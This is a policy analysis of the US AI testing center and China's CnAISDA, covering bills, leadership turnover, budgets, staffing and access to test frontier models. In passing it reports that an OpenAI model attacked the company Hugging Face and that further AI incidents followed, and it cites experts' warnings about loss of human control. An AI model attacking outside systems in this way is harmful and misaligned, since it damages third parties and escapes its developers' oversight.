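Washington Democrat Maria Cantwell and Indiana Republican Todd Young have reintroduced their 2024 Senate bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. It would create a prize competition and a program of testbeds where researchers can try out AI systems, according to a summary on FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page. It would also establish the center in law and have the Commerce Secretary appoint its director. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the House draft incorporates text from this act, so the senators' version of the center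 could pass as part of the larger package.

At least two other bills would let the government stop or delay a dangerous model, but neither would give that power to the center:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on July 23, grew out of the June draft. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model by emergency order if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk," as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains.
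- **The American AI Security Act**, introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. They would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying a model, though they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, are the sponsors.

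The FRONTIER Act has changed as AI incidents have accumulated. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee session in September and new language on containing AI systems. By December 1, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build more capable AI with little human involvement.

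These bills are evidence of Congress's views, which may differ from the president's. The unanimous committee vote suggests that both parties want the center to exist, but supporting a small office without compulsory powers shows little commitment. Support for compulsory powers is a better test, because lawmakers who vote for them risk angering a powerful industry. Some members of both parties have sponsored such powers, but neither chamber has passed them.

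### Who directs the US center

Formally, the Commerce Secretary oversees NIST, and the head of NIST is also the center's acting director. The White House appears to have taken some control in 2026. According to a report by the news site The Information, which CNA relayed on October 12, Lutnick had invited two White House officials six months earlier to co-manage the center, Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The administration also planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men.

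The Information relied on unnamed officials, as did AP in November. AP described staff reporting informally to a White House office, which suggests a looser arrangement than the one The Information described. Both reports indicate that the White House is drawing the center closer, but they differ on how formal the arrangement is. Neither establishes that the three officials have moved.

Critics told AP that the arrangement could politicize the center's work, and that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the AI industry. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Kratsios and Cairncross had received their invitation about four months earlier, if The Information's dates are right. This timing gives the critics some support, but it doesn't show that the two officials stopped the reports.

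The critics may also overestimate how much independence the center had to lose. Commerce Secretaries have always been able to replace its director and rewrite its mission, although AP calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. The changes are in how many political officials can pressure its staff and how close those officials are to the president.

Others see the move as a gain because staff closer to the president could win the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. This is plausible, since a warning about a dangerous model is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and a small office inside a standards agency is far below the president in the government hierarchy.

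However, it is uncertain how much influence the center would gain. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI work. It reports directly to him and his chief of staff. Neither Kratsios nor Cairncross was among the leaders he named, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The center's officials might therefore move to the White House and still be outside the group with the most access to Trump.

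The arrangement does not bind the government. If staff report informally, the White House can end the practice without revoking an order or explaining itself to Congress. A president might want the testers nearby either to act quickly on their warnings or to keep those warnings quiet, so the move itself is little evidence of commitment either way. What happens after the center finds something seriously wrong with an American company's model would be better evidence, especially if the company is about to release the model.

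### CnAISDA's legal status

The evidence for CnAISDA's official backing is a few public remarks. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and its main public advocate, wrote that it was "established with government support." The phrase does not specify which ministry gave the support, or whether it was money, a formal decision or simply permission. According to AI Frontiers, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, later publicly confirmed the government's backing.

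The official's remark matters because it came from inside the government. It also fits an earlier guess by Singer and colleagues that the commission might be CnAISDA's sponsor. Other candidates were the science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online services. One official's confirmation doesn't prove sponsorship, but if the commission is the sponsor, CnAISDA's closest patron is a body mainly concerned with economic growth. That would fit the network's Chinese name, which puts "development" before "safety".

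It is also unclear whether CnAISDA is a registered organization. A Chinese association normally needs approval from a supervising government body before it can register with the civil affairs authorities. Registration makes it a legal person, so it can hire staff, hold money and sign contracts in its own name. An unregistered network has to do these things through its members.

CnAISDA may be an unregistered network. Its Chinese name includes the word "network", and as of 2025 it appeared to have no dedicated staff or budget and used an address at Tsinghua. But a registered body can also borrow its staff and offices, so this evidence doesn't settle whether CnAISDA is registered.

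CnAISDA is weaker evidence of commitment than even the US center under the tying-hands test. Lutnick had to announce the change to the US center's mission publicly, and reporters could compare the old text with the new. If Beijing lost interest in CnAISDA, it could stop sending people to meetings under that name. The government would have no law to repeal or office to close, and the eight member institutions would carry on as before.

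The lack of a statute matters less in China than it would in the United States, but Chinese leaders could have made their commitment harder to abandon in other ways. The State Council, China's cabinet, could have founded the body by a published decision, or a ministry could have given it a duty to report on frontier models. Either would have put specific officials on record as responsible for the work. CnAISDA has neither, so no Chinese official will have failed to carry out an order if the early warning thresholds proposed in Paris never appear.

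## Funding

Congress has allotted the US center about $10 million a year since fiscal 2024. The White House has asked for about $27 million for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, but Congress has not approved the request. CnAISDA had no budget of its own in 2025, so its members had to pay for any joint work themselves.

### The US center's budget since 2024

Other figures given for the American budget range from $11 million to $55 million. Most are accurate but count different things. The table's figures for the center's yearly allocations come from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, and those for NIST's AI work as a whole come from NIST's April 2026 budget justification.

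| Fiscal year | US center | All NIST work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | — |
| 2025 | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | $51 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | $56 million |
| 2027, requested | $27 million or $28 million | $73 million |
| 2027, so far | Roughly the 2026 rate | Roughly the 2026 rate |

The statement that accompanied the fiscal 2026 spending law reserved "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" of NIST's AI money for the center, according to Federal Budget IQ, which follows federal spending. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could have given the center less without ignoring Congress.

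The center's budget is a separate figure, less than a fifth of the $55 million. An April 2026 letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and some two dozen other organizations lists the two figures separately.

The $15 million figure is a May 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It adds the $10 million from Congress to half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for agencies' technology projects, because the center received the loan over two years, fiscal 2025 and 2026. The government had approved the loan before the center became CAISI, for the narrower purpose of evaluating AI models and managing their risks. Both figures are defensible for 2026, but Congress has renewed only the $10 million from year to year.

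NIST's request for 2027 starts from $11 million, $1 million more than Congress's $10 million. The difference is probably an adjustment for rising costs. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, divides the planned $17 million increase in NIST's AI budget into $0.947 million for such adjustments and $16.053 million for expanding the center. Together with Congress's $10 million, these add up to exactly $27 million, the total in NIST's request.

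In June, NIST's budget and policy directors presented a slightly different total, with the center growing from $11 million to $28 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). They seem to have added the full $17 million to a base that already included the adjustment. The difference is too small to affect any judgment about the government's motives.

Money has not been the only limit on NIST's AI work. In fiscal 2025 the agency had $51.0 million for AI but committed only $38.2 million to salaries, contracts and other costs. It had 81 positions for the work but used the equivalent of 67 full-time employees, so slow hiring may explain part of the uncommitted money. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so they don't show whether the center had money left over.

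### What Congress has enacted for 2027

Congress has not enacted a full-year budget for fiscal 2027. A stopgap law keeps most spending near 2026 levels until December 11, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). By late November, the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate had passed none.

*December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) describes a second stopgap as the most likely next step. The White House budget office was preparing for one lasting until March 31, 2027. That is halfway through the fiscal year, so at the 2026 rate the center would have received about $5 million by then. If Congress then granted the full $27 million, the center would have $22 million for the remaining six months and would probably struggle to hire fast enough to spend it well.

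The spending bill in the House would provide $725.4 million for all of NIST's laboratory programs, $3.8 million less than the White House requested and $118.5 million less than in 2026. With that total, NIST could expand the center only by cutting other programs more deeply.

### What the money buys

The Institute for Progress estimated what the tasks assigned to the center by the Trump administration would cost. A limited center would need $26 million a year. It could run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, but would leave many secondary tasks undone. A center equipped for all its tasks would need $84 million. The White House's request is close to the lower estimate.

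The think tank's cost model also roughly estimates how many staff and how much computing each sum would buy. It uses a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other employment costs, so one post costs about $350,000 a year. Other overheads add 10 percent to staff costs. Outside contracts then add 10 percent of that subtotal, and computing adds 8 percent.

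For every $100 that the center spends on staff, it therefore spends $10 on other overheads, $11 on contracts and $8.80 on computing, or $129.80 altogether. With $10 million it could spend about $7.7 million on staff:

$10 million ÷ 1.298 ≈ $7.7 million

$7.7 million ÷ $350,000 ≈ 22 posts

The same calculation gives these results for larger budgets:

| Yearly budget | Source of the figure | Posts | Computing |
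|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's current allocation | 22 | $0.7 million |
| $27 million | White House request for 2027 | 59 | $1.8 million |
| $84 million | Institute for Progress, all tasks | 185 | $5.7 million |
| $100 million | Representative Obernolte | 220 | $6.8 million |

These counts of posts include managers and support staff as well as testers. The model also applies the same rate to everyone, so it overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

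NIST would divide its new money differently. The $16 million increase would create 34 posts, including five for AI evaluation scientists and two for offensive cyber specialists. Because NIST expects to fill the posts gradually, pay and benefits would cost only $5.1 million in the first year. The other $11 million would go to research contracts ($3.0 million), outside services ($2.1 million), communications and utilities ($1.9 million), equipment ($1.8 million) and smaller items. Computing isn't listed separately, so NIST could be planning to spend considerably more on it than the model assumes.

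The plan's low salaries are a weakness, because more posts will not help much if the center can't fill them. NIST would pay its new scientists and engineers between about $144,000 and $169,000, well below the think tank's figure, which is itself modest compared with pay at AI companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House science committee in July that the government has trouble recruiting testers because they can easily earn more in the private sector.

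### Proposals for a larger budget

Jay Obernolte, whose bill would establish the center in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, ten times its current allocation and five times the $20 million in his bill. In June he proposed an amendment to raise the bill's figure to $100 million, then withdrew it. Roll Call reported that he called $20 million "insufficient" but acknowledged that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more than $20 million but did not want the figure to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the amendment.

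Even a successful amendment wouldn't have given the center any money, because an authorization bill only sets how much Congress may later provide. A separate spending bill has to provide it. Lawmakers can therefore support $100 million in an authorization bill with little effect on other programs. A vote for $100 million in a spending bill would be much better evidence that they take frontier AI risk seriously, because they would have to find the money within a fixed total.

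Obernolte repeated his estimate in July, the day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kratsios agreed that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources." The White House had prepared its $27 million request months earlier, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which both have much stronger cyber abilities than their predecessors. The request therefore doesn't show how the administration would respond to the events of 2026.

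The stopgap negotiations gave the administration a chance to revise its position. In late November the White House asked Congress to exempt certain programs from the 2026 spending levels. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) gives examples, including $2 billion more for NASA's Artemis moon program and $5 billion for Golden Dome, a missile defense system. The examples do not include the center, but they are not the whole list. The request for fiscal 2028 will be better evidence, because the administration will have had time to consider the year's incidents.

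### The British institute

Britain spends far more on its institute, now called the AI Security Institute. AP put the American center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the news site Transformer, reported that the British institute had almost six times the center's funding. The two estimates may be consistent, because Transformer's ratio implies slightly less than $90 million if the site counted the loan and started from $15 million.

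The gap between American and British funding is much wider as a share of government spending. The Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on its center to match Britain's share. This figure is more useful for comparing how much each government sacrifices, since an $80 million institute takes a larger share of Britain's public money than it would of America's. It is a poor guide to what the center needs, because testing a model costs about the same for a large country as for a small one.

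British spending is also imperfect evidence of concern about frontier risk, because Britain has fewer leading AI developers than the United States, and a respected testing institute gives it influence over a technology that mostly comes from abroad. But British spending does show that a government that wants a much larger institute can find useful work for it, so the American budget can't be excused on the grounds that $10 million is simply what such an institute costs.

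### Whether the requested increase shows commitment

NIST justified the increase by saying it would speed up American innovation, spread American AI abroad and promote "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors." A government could want all of this without worrying about frontier risk, so the stated purpose is a problem under the sunk-cost test.

The detailed plan gives more reason to think the administration is concerned about frontier AI risk. About $11 million of the $16 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The wider purpose includes cyber, chemical and biological threats. If the administration wanted only to sell American AI, it could have spent the money on trade promotion and would not need offensive cyber specialists.

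The language about dominance may also reflect the budget process more than the views of the people who wanted the money. According to Gates and Szakal's slides, officials align NIST's request with the administration's priorities twice, first in the Commerce Department and then at the White House. A NIST official worried about biological weapons would therefore have had good reason to describe the tests as a way to beat China.

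The request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programs by about 14 percent from 2026 while nearly tripling the center's budget. Funding for quantum research would drop from $90 million to $62 million, and for biotechnology from $57 million to $38 million. This shows the administration ranked AI testing above other NIST work. However, it wanted to shrink much of NIST anyway, so it may not have seen those cuts as a sacrifice.

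Rivalry with China explains the planned tests nearly as well as concern about AI risk does, since the tests would also show how American and Chinese models compare. The remaining $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values," a goal that has little to do with catastrophic harm. Loss of control does not appear in the stated purpose of the increase.

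The sum is also small. The $5 billion for Golden Dome is about 185 times the center's entire requested budget. If the pattern in Quek's experiments holds here, an extra $16 million would add little to the US government's credibility.

The president has requested the increase, but the request commits the government to little until Congress approves the money and an agency spends it. If the administration had considered the matter urgent, it could have moved existing money to the center sooner. The increase is about 2 percent of NIST's laboratory funding, and the Institute for Progress estimates that officials have considerable discretion over roughly 70 percent of the account that includes the laboratory programs. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-time expenses. AP still gave the center's allocation as $10 million in November, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that officials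 had not moved much money to it.

A later decision by the administration also makes the request less convincing. NIST measures the success of the increase by the number of published test reports on frontier models. It promised eight in 2027 with the extra money and four without it, rising to twelve and five by 2029. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments, two months after NIST sent Congress those targets. The center may still do the tests and share the results inside the government, so the money would not necessarily be wasted, but Congress might never see the results it paid for.

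The request is slight evidence that the administration takes misuse seriously, because a government unconcerned about misuse would be somewhat less likely to pay for tests of American models for chemical and biological dangers. The request is almost no evidence of concern about loss of control. If Congress provides the money and the center spends it on difficult tests of American models, the evidence of commitment will be stronger.

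### CnAISDA's missing budget

AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that CnAISDA had no budget of its own, had no website in Chinese, and was not set up to do much research, testing or policy work independently. The report came within months of CnAISDA's launch, so the institute's finances may have changed since.

The combined budgets of the Chinese institute's eight members are not a useful measure of its funding because they cover much more than AI safety. Tsinghua and Peking University spend most of their money on teaching and unrelated research, CCID provides services to industry, and BAAI both builds and tests AI. Counting their whole budgets as safety spending would be like counting all of NIST's $1.85 billion as the US center's budget.

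Even a member's spending on AI is hard to divide between safety and other work. Suppose a laboratory buys a cluster of chips, then spends ten months training a new model on it and two months testing models for dangerous abilities. An accountant could assign one-sixth of the cluster's cost to safety. But the laboratory might have bought the same cluster without the tests, in which case the tests only added electricity and staff costs and delayed other projects by two months. Assigning one-sixth of the cost measures how the laboratory used its equipment, while counting only what the tests added comes closer to what it gave up for safety.

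Several members also worked on AI safety before CnAISDA existed and would probably have continued without it. Their older projects are evidence of Chinese experts' concern, but they aren't a cost of creating CnAISDA. Only money that the government added for frontier safety, or moved to it from something else, would pass the sunk-cost test.

The missing budget arguably shows indifference. A coordinating body needs at least a few people to organize joint tests, compare results and follow up on promises, and their salaries would cost the Chinese state almost nothing. Without them, each member can put its own work first. Beijing also has less excuse than Washington, because an American administration has to persuade Congress to pay for a larger center, while the Chinese leadership faces no comparable opposition in its legislature. AI Frontiers concluded that frontier safety was a lower priority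 for China than AI development and economic growth.

However, China's institute may have needed little central funding because it is a coalition whose members already had researchers, computers and offices. The government could support safety work by giving grants directly to those members. A large central budget might also have revived the 2024 contest over who would represent China, because the members would have had to compete for the money. Chinese testers can also save money on some work by using existing tools. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory used evaluation software from the British institute when it tested models for frontier risks in 2025.

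The second case better explains the missing budget, though it does not show that Beijing is committed. Most coalitions of existing institutions would have small central budgets whether or not their governments cared about frontier risk, so the lack of a budget adds little evidence beyond the choice of a coalition. The lack of a budget does show that CnAISDA was cheap to create, so its existence is not a costly signal.

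The members' financial accounts could still contain better evidence of Beijing's priorities. If a ministry had given the Shanghai AI Laboratory new money specifically to test Chinese models for loss of control, that would be stronger evidence than a well-funded secretariat at Tsinghua that mainly sent speakers to conferences.

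## Staff and leadership

The US center employs its own technical staff but has had trouble keeping a director. CnAISDA's leaders include some of China's best-known AI experts, but as of 2025 it had no dedicated staff.

### The size of the US center

The center's exact headcount is uncertain, so its budget is the best guide to its size. At the salary in the Institute for Progress's cost model, $10 million a year pays for about 22 posts. NIST plans to pay its new scientists less, and at $156,500, the midpoint of its planned range, the same money would pay for about 27 posts. The table applies both salaries to each year's available funding.

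| Fiscal year | Money available | Posts it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | 22 to 27 |
| 2025 and 2026 | About $15 million a year | 33 to 41 |
| 2027, at the stopgap rate | About $10 million a year | 22 to 27 |

The actual number of employees may be lower, because NIST did not keep all its AI positions filled in fiscal 2025. The drop in 2027 comes from the end of the technology loan. Unless the center has found other money, it has had about a third less to pay its staff since October. In the November story that ABC News carried, AP mentioned departures from the center but did not say how many people had left or why.

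Britain's institute, by comparison, started with more than 100 full-time staff, according to Singer and colleagues. NIST plans to add 34 posts to the American center, which would roughly double its staff but still leave it smaller than the British institute was at its start.

Not all of these posts are for testers. The Institute for Progress estimates that comparable organizations have one support worker for every six to ten technical staff. If the center had 33 employees in 2026, about 28 to 30 of them would have been technical. The center had seventeen assignments under the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which would leave fewer than two technical staff for each.

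The center can get some help from other agencies. The Institute for Progress expects the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security to share the work of designing chemical and biological tests, since they already have the specialists. More federal experts could therefore work on these dangers than the center itself employs.

### Experts, loans and partners

In December 2025, NIST invited AI experts to express interest in working with the center. Smith (2026), in *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, listed the people it wanted:

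- software engineers, AI research engineers and AI research scientists
- specialists in cybersecurity and biosecurity
- computational and structural biologists
- researchers who measure how AI systems perform in real working conditions

The center has offices in Washington and in downtown San Francisco, close to several of the companies whose models it tests. Its recruiting list is some evidence of concern about biological weapons, because a government that wanted an institute only for appearances would have little use for structural biologists. The list is weaker evidence of concern about loss of control. The suggested projects included looking for political bias in foreign models but not studying loss of control, although an AI research scientist could study that too. The list shows only whom the center hoped to recruit, and it may not have found them all.

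NIST let experts join as federal employees, come as guest researchers, or collaborate through nonprofit organizations. The Institute for Progress suggested two more ways to add people quickly. Other federal agencies could lend the center employees, known as detailees, and keep paying them. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the center could also borrow people from outside the federal government, for example from universities.

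These staff loans are weaker evidence of commitment than permanent jobs, because the lender can take its people back and the center may not be paying for them. The Institute for Progress considered such loans a stopgap that was not enough even for a limited center.

Membership of the center's consortium is even weaker evidence. NIST set up the consortium in 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations, which advise on the center's work and contribute to it. Their employees don't work for the center, and many work for companies that build or sell AI. The center is a small office, and including these employees in its headcount would overstate its size.

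Low pay makes it harder for the center to attract staff, but the administration has some room to raise it. According to the Institute for Progress, NIST can already use special hiring authorities to pay senior researchers and team leaders more than the top of the federal pay scale. A bill called the EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work, including fellowships. That would bring in talent without more money from Congress, but AI companies could end up paying for some of the people who test their models.

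### Four heads since 2024

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, resigned shortly after Trump took office in January 2025. It is less clear who ran the center day to day for about the next fourteen months. NIST itself had only an acting head, Craig Burkhardt, from January 2025 until spring 2026, according to ANSI's *Senate Confirms Arvind Raman as NIST Director* (2026).

Collin Burns became the center's director in April 2026 and left within a week. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time.

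The reports connect Burns's removal to the White House's dispute with Anthropic rather than to ethics rules. If they are right, the White House cared more about his association with the company than about his knowledge of frontier models. There is a legitimate reason to keep a former employee of an AI company out of the job, since he would oversee tests of his old employer's models and its competitors', but Burns could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic.

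His appointment also shows that somebody in the government wanted a director with experience inside a leading AI company, which a purely symbolic center would not have needed. The White House then overruled that choice, so the episode is clearer evidence of disagreement or poor coordination within the administration than of indifference to frontier risk. It may also have discouraged other candidates, because many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at companies like Anthropic.

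Chris Fall took over later in April. In Trump's first term, he had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and served as acting head of the department's agency for advanced energy research. Before that he worked at the Office of Naval Research. He resigned in July, after three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

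Accounts differ on whether Fall was meant to stay. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites an official who said his appointment was interim from the start. If so, his departure is less surprising, but the administration had also gone without a permanent director since April. The official had an interest in making the resignation look planned, and news reports in July simply called Fall the director.

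Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the center's acting head when Fall left and now runs it alongside the rest of NIST. The Senate had confirmed him as NIST director on May 18. It was his first federal job, and he had previously been dean of engineering at Purdue University. HSToday's *Arvind Raman Confirmed as New National Institute of Standards and Technology Director* lists his research fields as atomic force microscopy, human biomechanics and electronics manufacturing.

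Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported that Raman was considering candidates for the permanent post in July, according to Bennet, but that the Commerce Department gave no date for an appointment. AP found the post still open on November 8, and the administration had apparently named nobody by late November.

The post has stayed vacant even though the government had good reason to fill it. Fall left in the same month that OpenAI disclosed its model's attack on Hugging Face, and more incidents followed. The Commerce Secretary can choose a director without a Senate vote, so opposition in Congress can't be the reason for the delay. The reason may be a shortage of willing candidates. The last two directors lasted three months and less than a week, and the next would have to work under a White House that plans to move some of the center's senior officials into its own offices.

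Frequent changes in leadership don't necessarily stop technical work, because engineers can run a test they have already designed whoever is in charge. The center's staff assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 even though the center had three heads between April and July.

The staff need a director more when a result is unwelcome. If they found that an American company's new model could help a novice make a pathogen, someone would have to press the company to delay the release, warn the White House and perhaps defend the finding against officials who wanted to suppress it. An acting head who also has a whole agency to run has less time to do this. A director who has just seen a predecessor removed also has less reason to try.

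The center may already have lost influence. In July the White House began Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV noted that the White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but not the center, which tests models for cyber abilities. The center's staff could still take part through the department, so the omission alone is weak evidence of lost influence.

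The turnover is evidence that the institute has weak capacity and that the government has placed almost no constraints on itself. It is weaker evidence about whether the administration believes frontier risk is serious. An administration that worried about the risk could still choose badly or quarrel over appointments, but it would be less likely to leave the post open for four months after a serious incident.

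### The people behind CnAISDA

CnAISDA's leaders have much longer records on AI risk than most of the people who have run the US center. They also have several kinds of access to the Chinese state. This access matters more than it usually would because academics are one of the main ways policy ideas reach China's leaders.

**Fu Ying**, CnAISDA's main public advocate, was one of the highest-ranking women in the foreign ministry's history. She leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks with American think tanks about AI and national security. In 2019 she led work on a set of AI principles, including that AI should be safe and controllable. Her access comes from her former office and diplomatic contacts. Yet Singer and colleagues did not find her name on CnAISDA's website.

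**Andrew Yao** is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter. He leads Tsinghua's College of AI and an institute there whose undergraduate program, the Yao Class, has trained founders and researchers at leading Chinese AI companies. He helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings about existential risk. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

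**Xue Lan** has the most direct route to policy. He advises the State Council and chaired the expert committee that wrote the science ministry's 2021 AI ethics norms. He also runs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which co-hosted CnAISDA's launch. He and Yao helped write a 2024 *Science* article that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems."

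**Zeng Yi**, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance policy. He also served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI and briefed the Security Council in 2023, when he warned that advanced AI might cause human extinction. He is the only one of these four who also runs an institute that tests models for a government, in his case Beijing's municipal government.

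**Zhou Bowen** and **Wei Kai** are less prominent abroad but closer to technical work. Zhou is at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Wei is at CAICT, both of which test AI models. AI Frontiers lists them among CnAISDA's leaders, along with Xu Wei of Yao's institute at Tsinghua. Their access to the state comes mainly through their institutions, which routinely work with government bodies.

None of them is known to work for CnAISDA full time. It still uses Tsinghua's contact details, and AI Frontiers found no dedicated staff after the July 2025 Shanghai conference. Singer and colleagues thought Fu, Yao and Xue could form part of a secretariat if one were created. It is unclear whether CnAISDA has one now.

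CnAISDA can hold events without employees. At the 2025 Shanghai conference it held several panels with foreign experts, presumably with help from its members' staff. Work that continues between conferences is harder. If two members tested the same model and got different results, someone would have to compare their methods and arrange another test, and that person would work for a university or laboratory whose own projects would usually come first.

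The American testers lack a settled leader who can speak for them, while CnAISDA has leaders with authority but no testers of its own. The Chinese government could quickly assign it staff from the member institutions, and the American administration could quickly appoint a director. Both steps would cost very little, so a lack of money does not justify failing to take them.

### Sincere experts and their governments

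Singer and colleagues think that CnAISDA's founders are genuinely concerned about frontier risk, but that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions of AI. They call CnAISDA a "passport" to those discussions.

The founders seem sincere. Yao was already famous when he began to warn about extinction, so he didn't need the subject to build his reputation. Zeng and Xue worked on AI risk before anyone proposed a Chinese institute. But their warnings are evidence about the government's views only if a government that shared their concern would have been more likely to choose them than one that didn't.

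The selection of Yao, Xue and Zeng is only weak evidence that the Chinese government takes frontier AI risk seriously. A government that wanted only influence abroad would also choose people whom foreign scientists knew and trusted, and these three had earned much of that trust by warning about catastrophic risk. They also kept their other positions, so the government gave up little of their time by appointing them.

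Fu's article about CnAISDA's launch shows how hard it can be to separate the motives. She called for the major powers to cooperate against catastrophic risks and defended open models, which anyone can download and modify. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, had warned that releasing increasingly powerful models this way could lead to catastrophe. Fu acknowledged that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their faults are also easier for outsiders to find. That is a serious argument, but it also suits China, which has many of the leading developers of open models.

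Statements to a Chinese audience are harder to explain as diplomacy. The ethics norms from Xue's committee were domestic policy and came two years before the first safety institutes. The government promotes AI as a source of economic growth, but it has also allowed Yao to warn about extinction at a major conference in Shanghai, so officials at least don't treat the subject as an embarrassment.

The experts may have persuaded some leaders as well. In April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues took this as a sign that the group around CnAISDA might be influencing Xi. But the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek that January had given the leadership another reason to study AI, so the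 session may have had little to do with CnAISDA.

The same problem applies to American testers. An engineer's choice to work at NIST for less than an AI company would pay is good evidence that she cares about the work, but it is little evidence of the president's views, since the president may not know about her. The administration's own choices are better evidence. It removed a director who had worked at a frontier company and then left the job without a permanent replacement.

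The Chinese government has treated its experts with more respect, at least in public, but as of 2025 it had not given them staff to pursue their concerns through CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues also found that CnAISDA's work abroad had not yet led to substantial safety policy at home, particularly rigorous testing of China's own frontier models. The government had benefited from the experts' reputation in its diplomacy, but it had not accepted the constraints on Chinese developers that the experts' warnings implied.

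## Testing of frontier models and publication of results

The US center tests American AI models before companies release them, but it appears to have published few of the results. In June 2026, officials reportedly ordered it to stop publishing them. CnAISDA tests no models itself, but several of its members do. In 2025, one published tests for dangers that the US center's reports rarely cover.

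### How the US center gets access

In August 2024 the US AISI signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after public release. It would also study with them how to measure and reduce safety risks, and it planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest improvements to the models.

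Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) pointed out that the center went on testing after Trump took office, although many people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. On May 5, 2026, the center announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

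NIST added that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. These were most likely the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, although Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) described the renegotiated deal as one with the three other companies.

In 2024, NIST described the purpose of the agreements in terms of safety risks and ways to mitigate them, but it later wrote instead of national security and "the state of international AI competition." Even so, the testers' access may have improved. Developers now often give them versions of a model with weakened or missing safeguards, so they can measure what the model can do rather than how often it refuses. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part through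 the TRAINS Taskforce.

A developer can refuse any of this. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the 2024 memoranda as not legally binding, and the center has no compulsory powers to fall back on. A company could legally refuse to:

- hand over a model at all, or before its release
- supply a version without safeguards
- give the testers enough time to do thorough work
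- change the model or delay its release because of what they found

NIST listed "voluntary product improvements" among the aims of the 2026 agreements but gave no examples.

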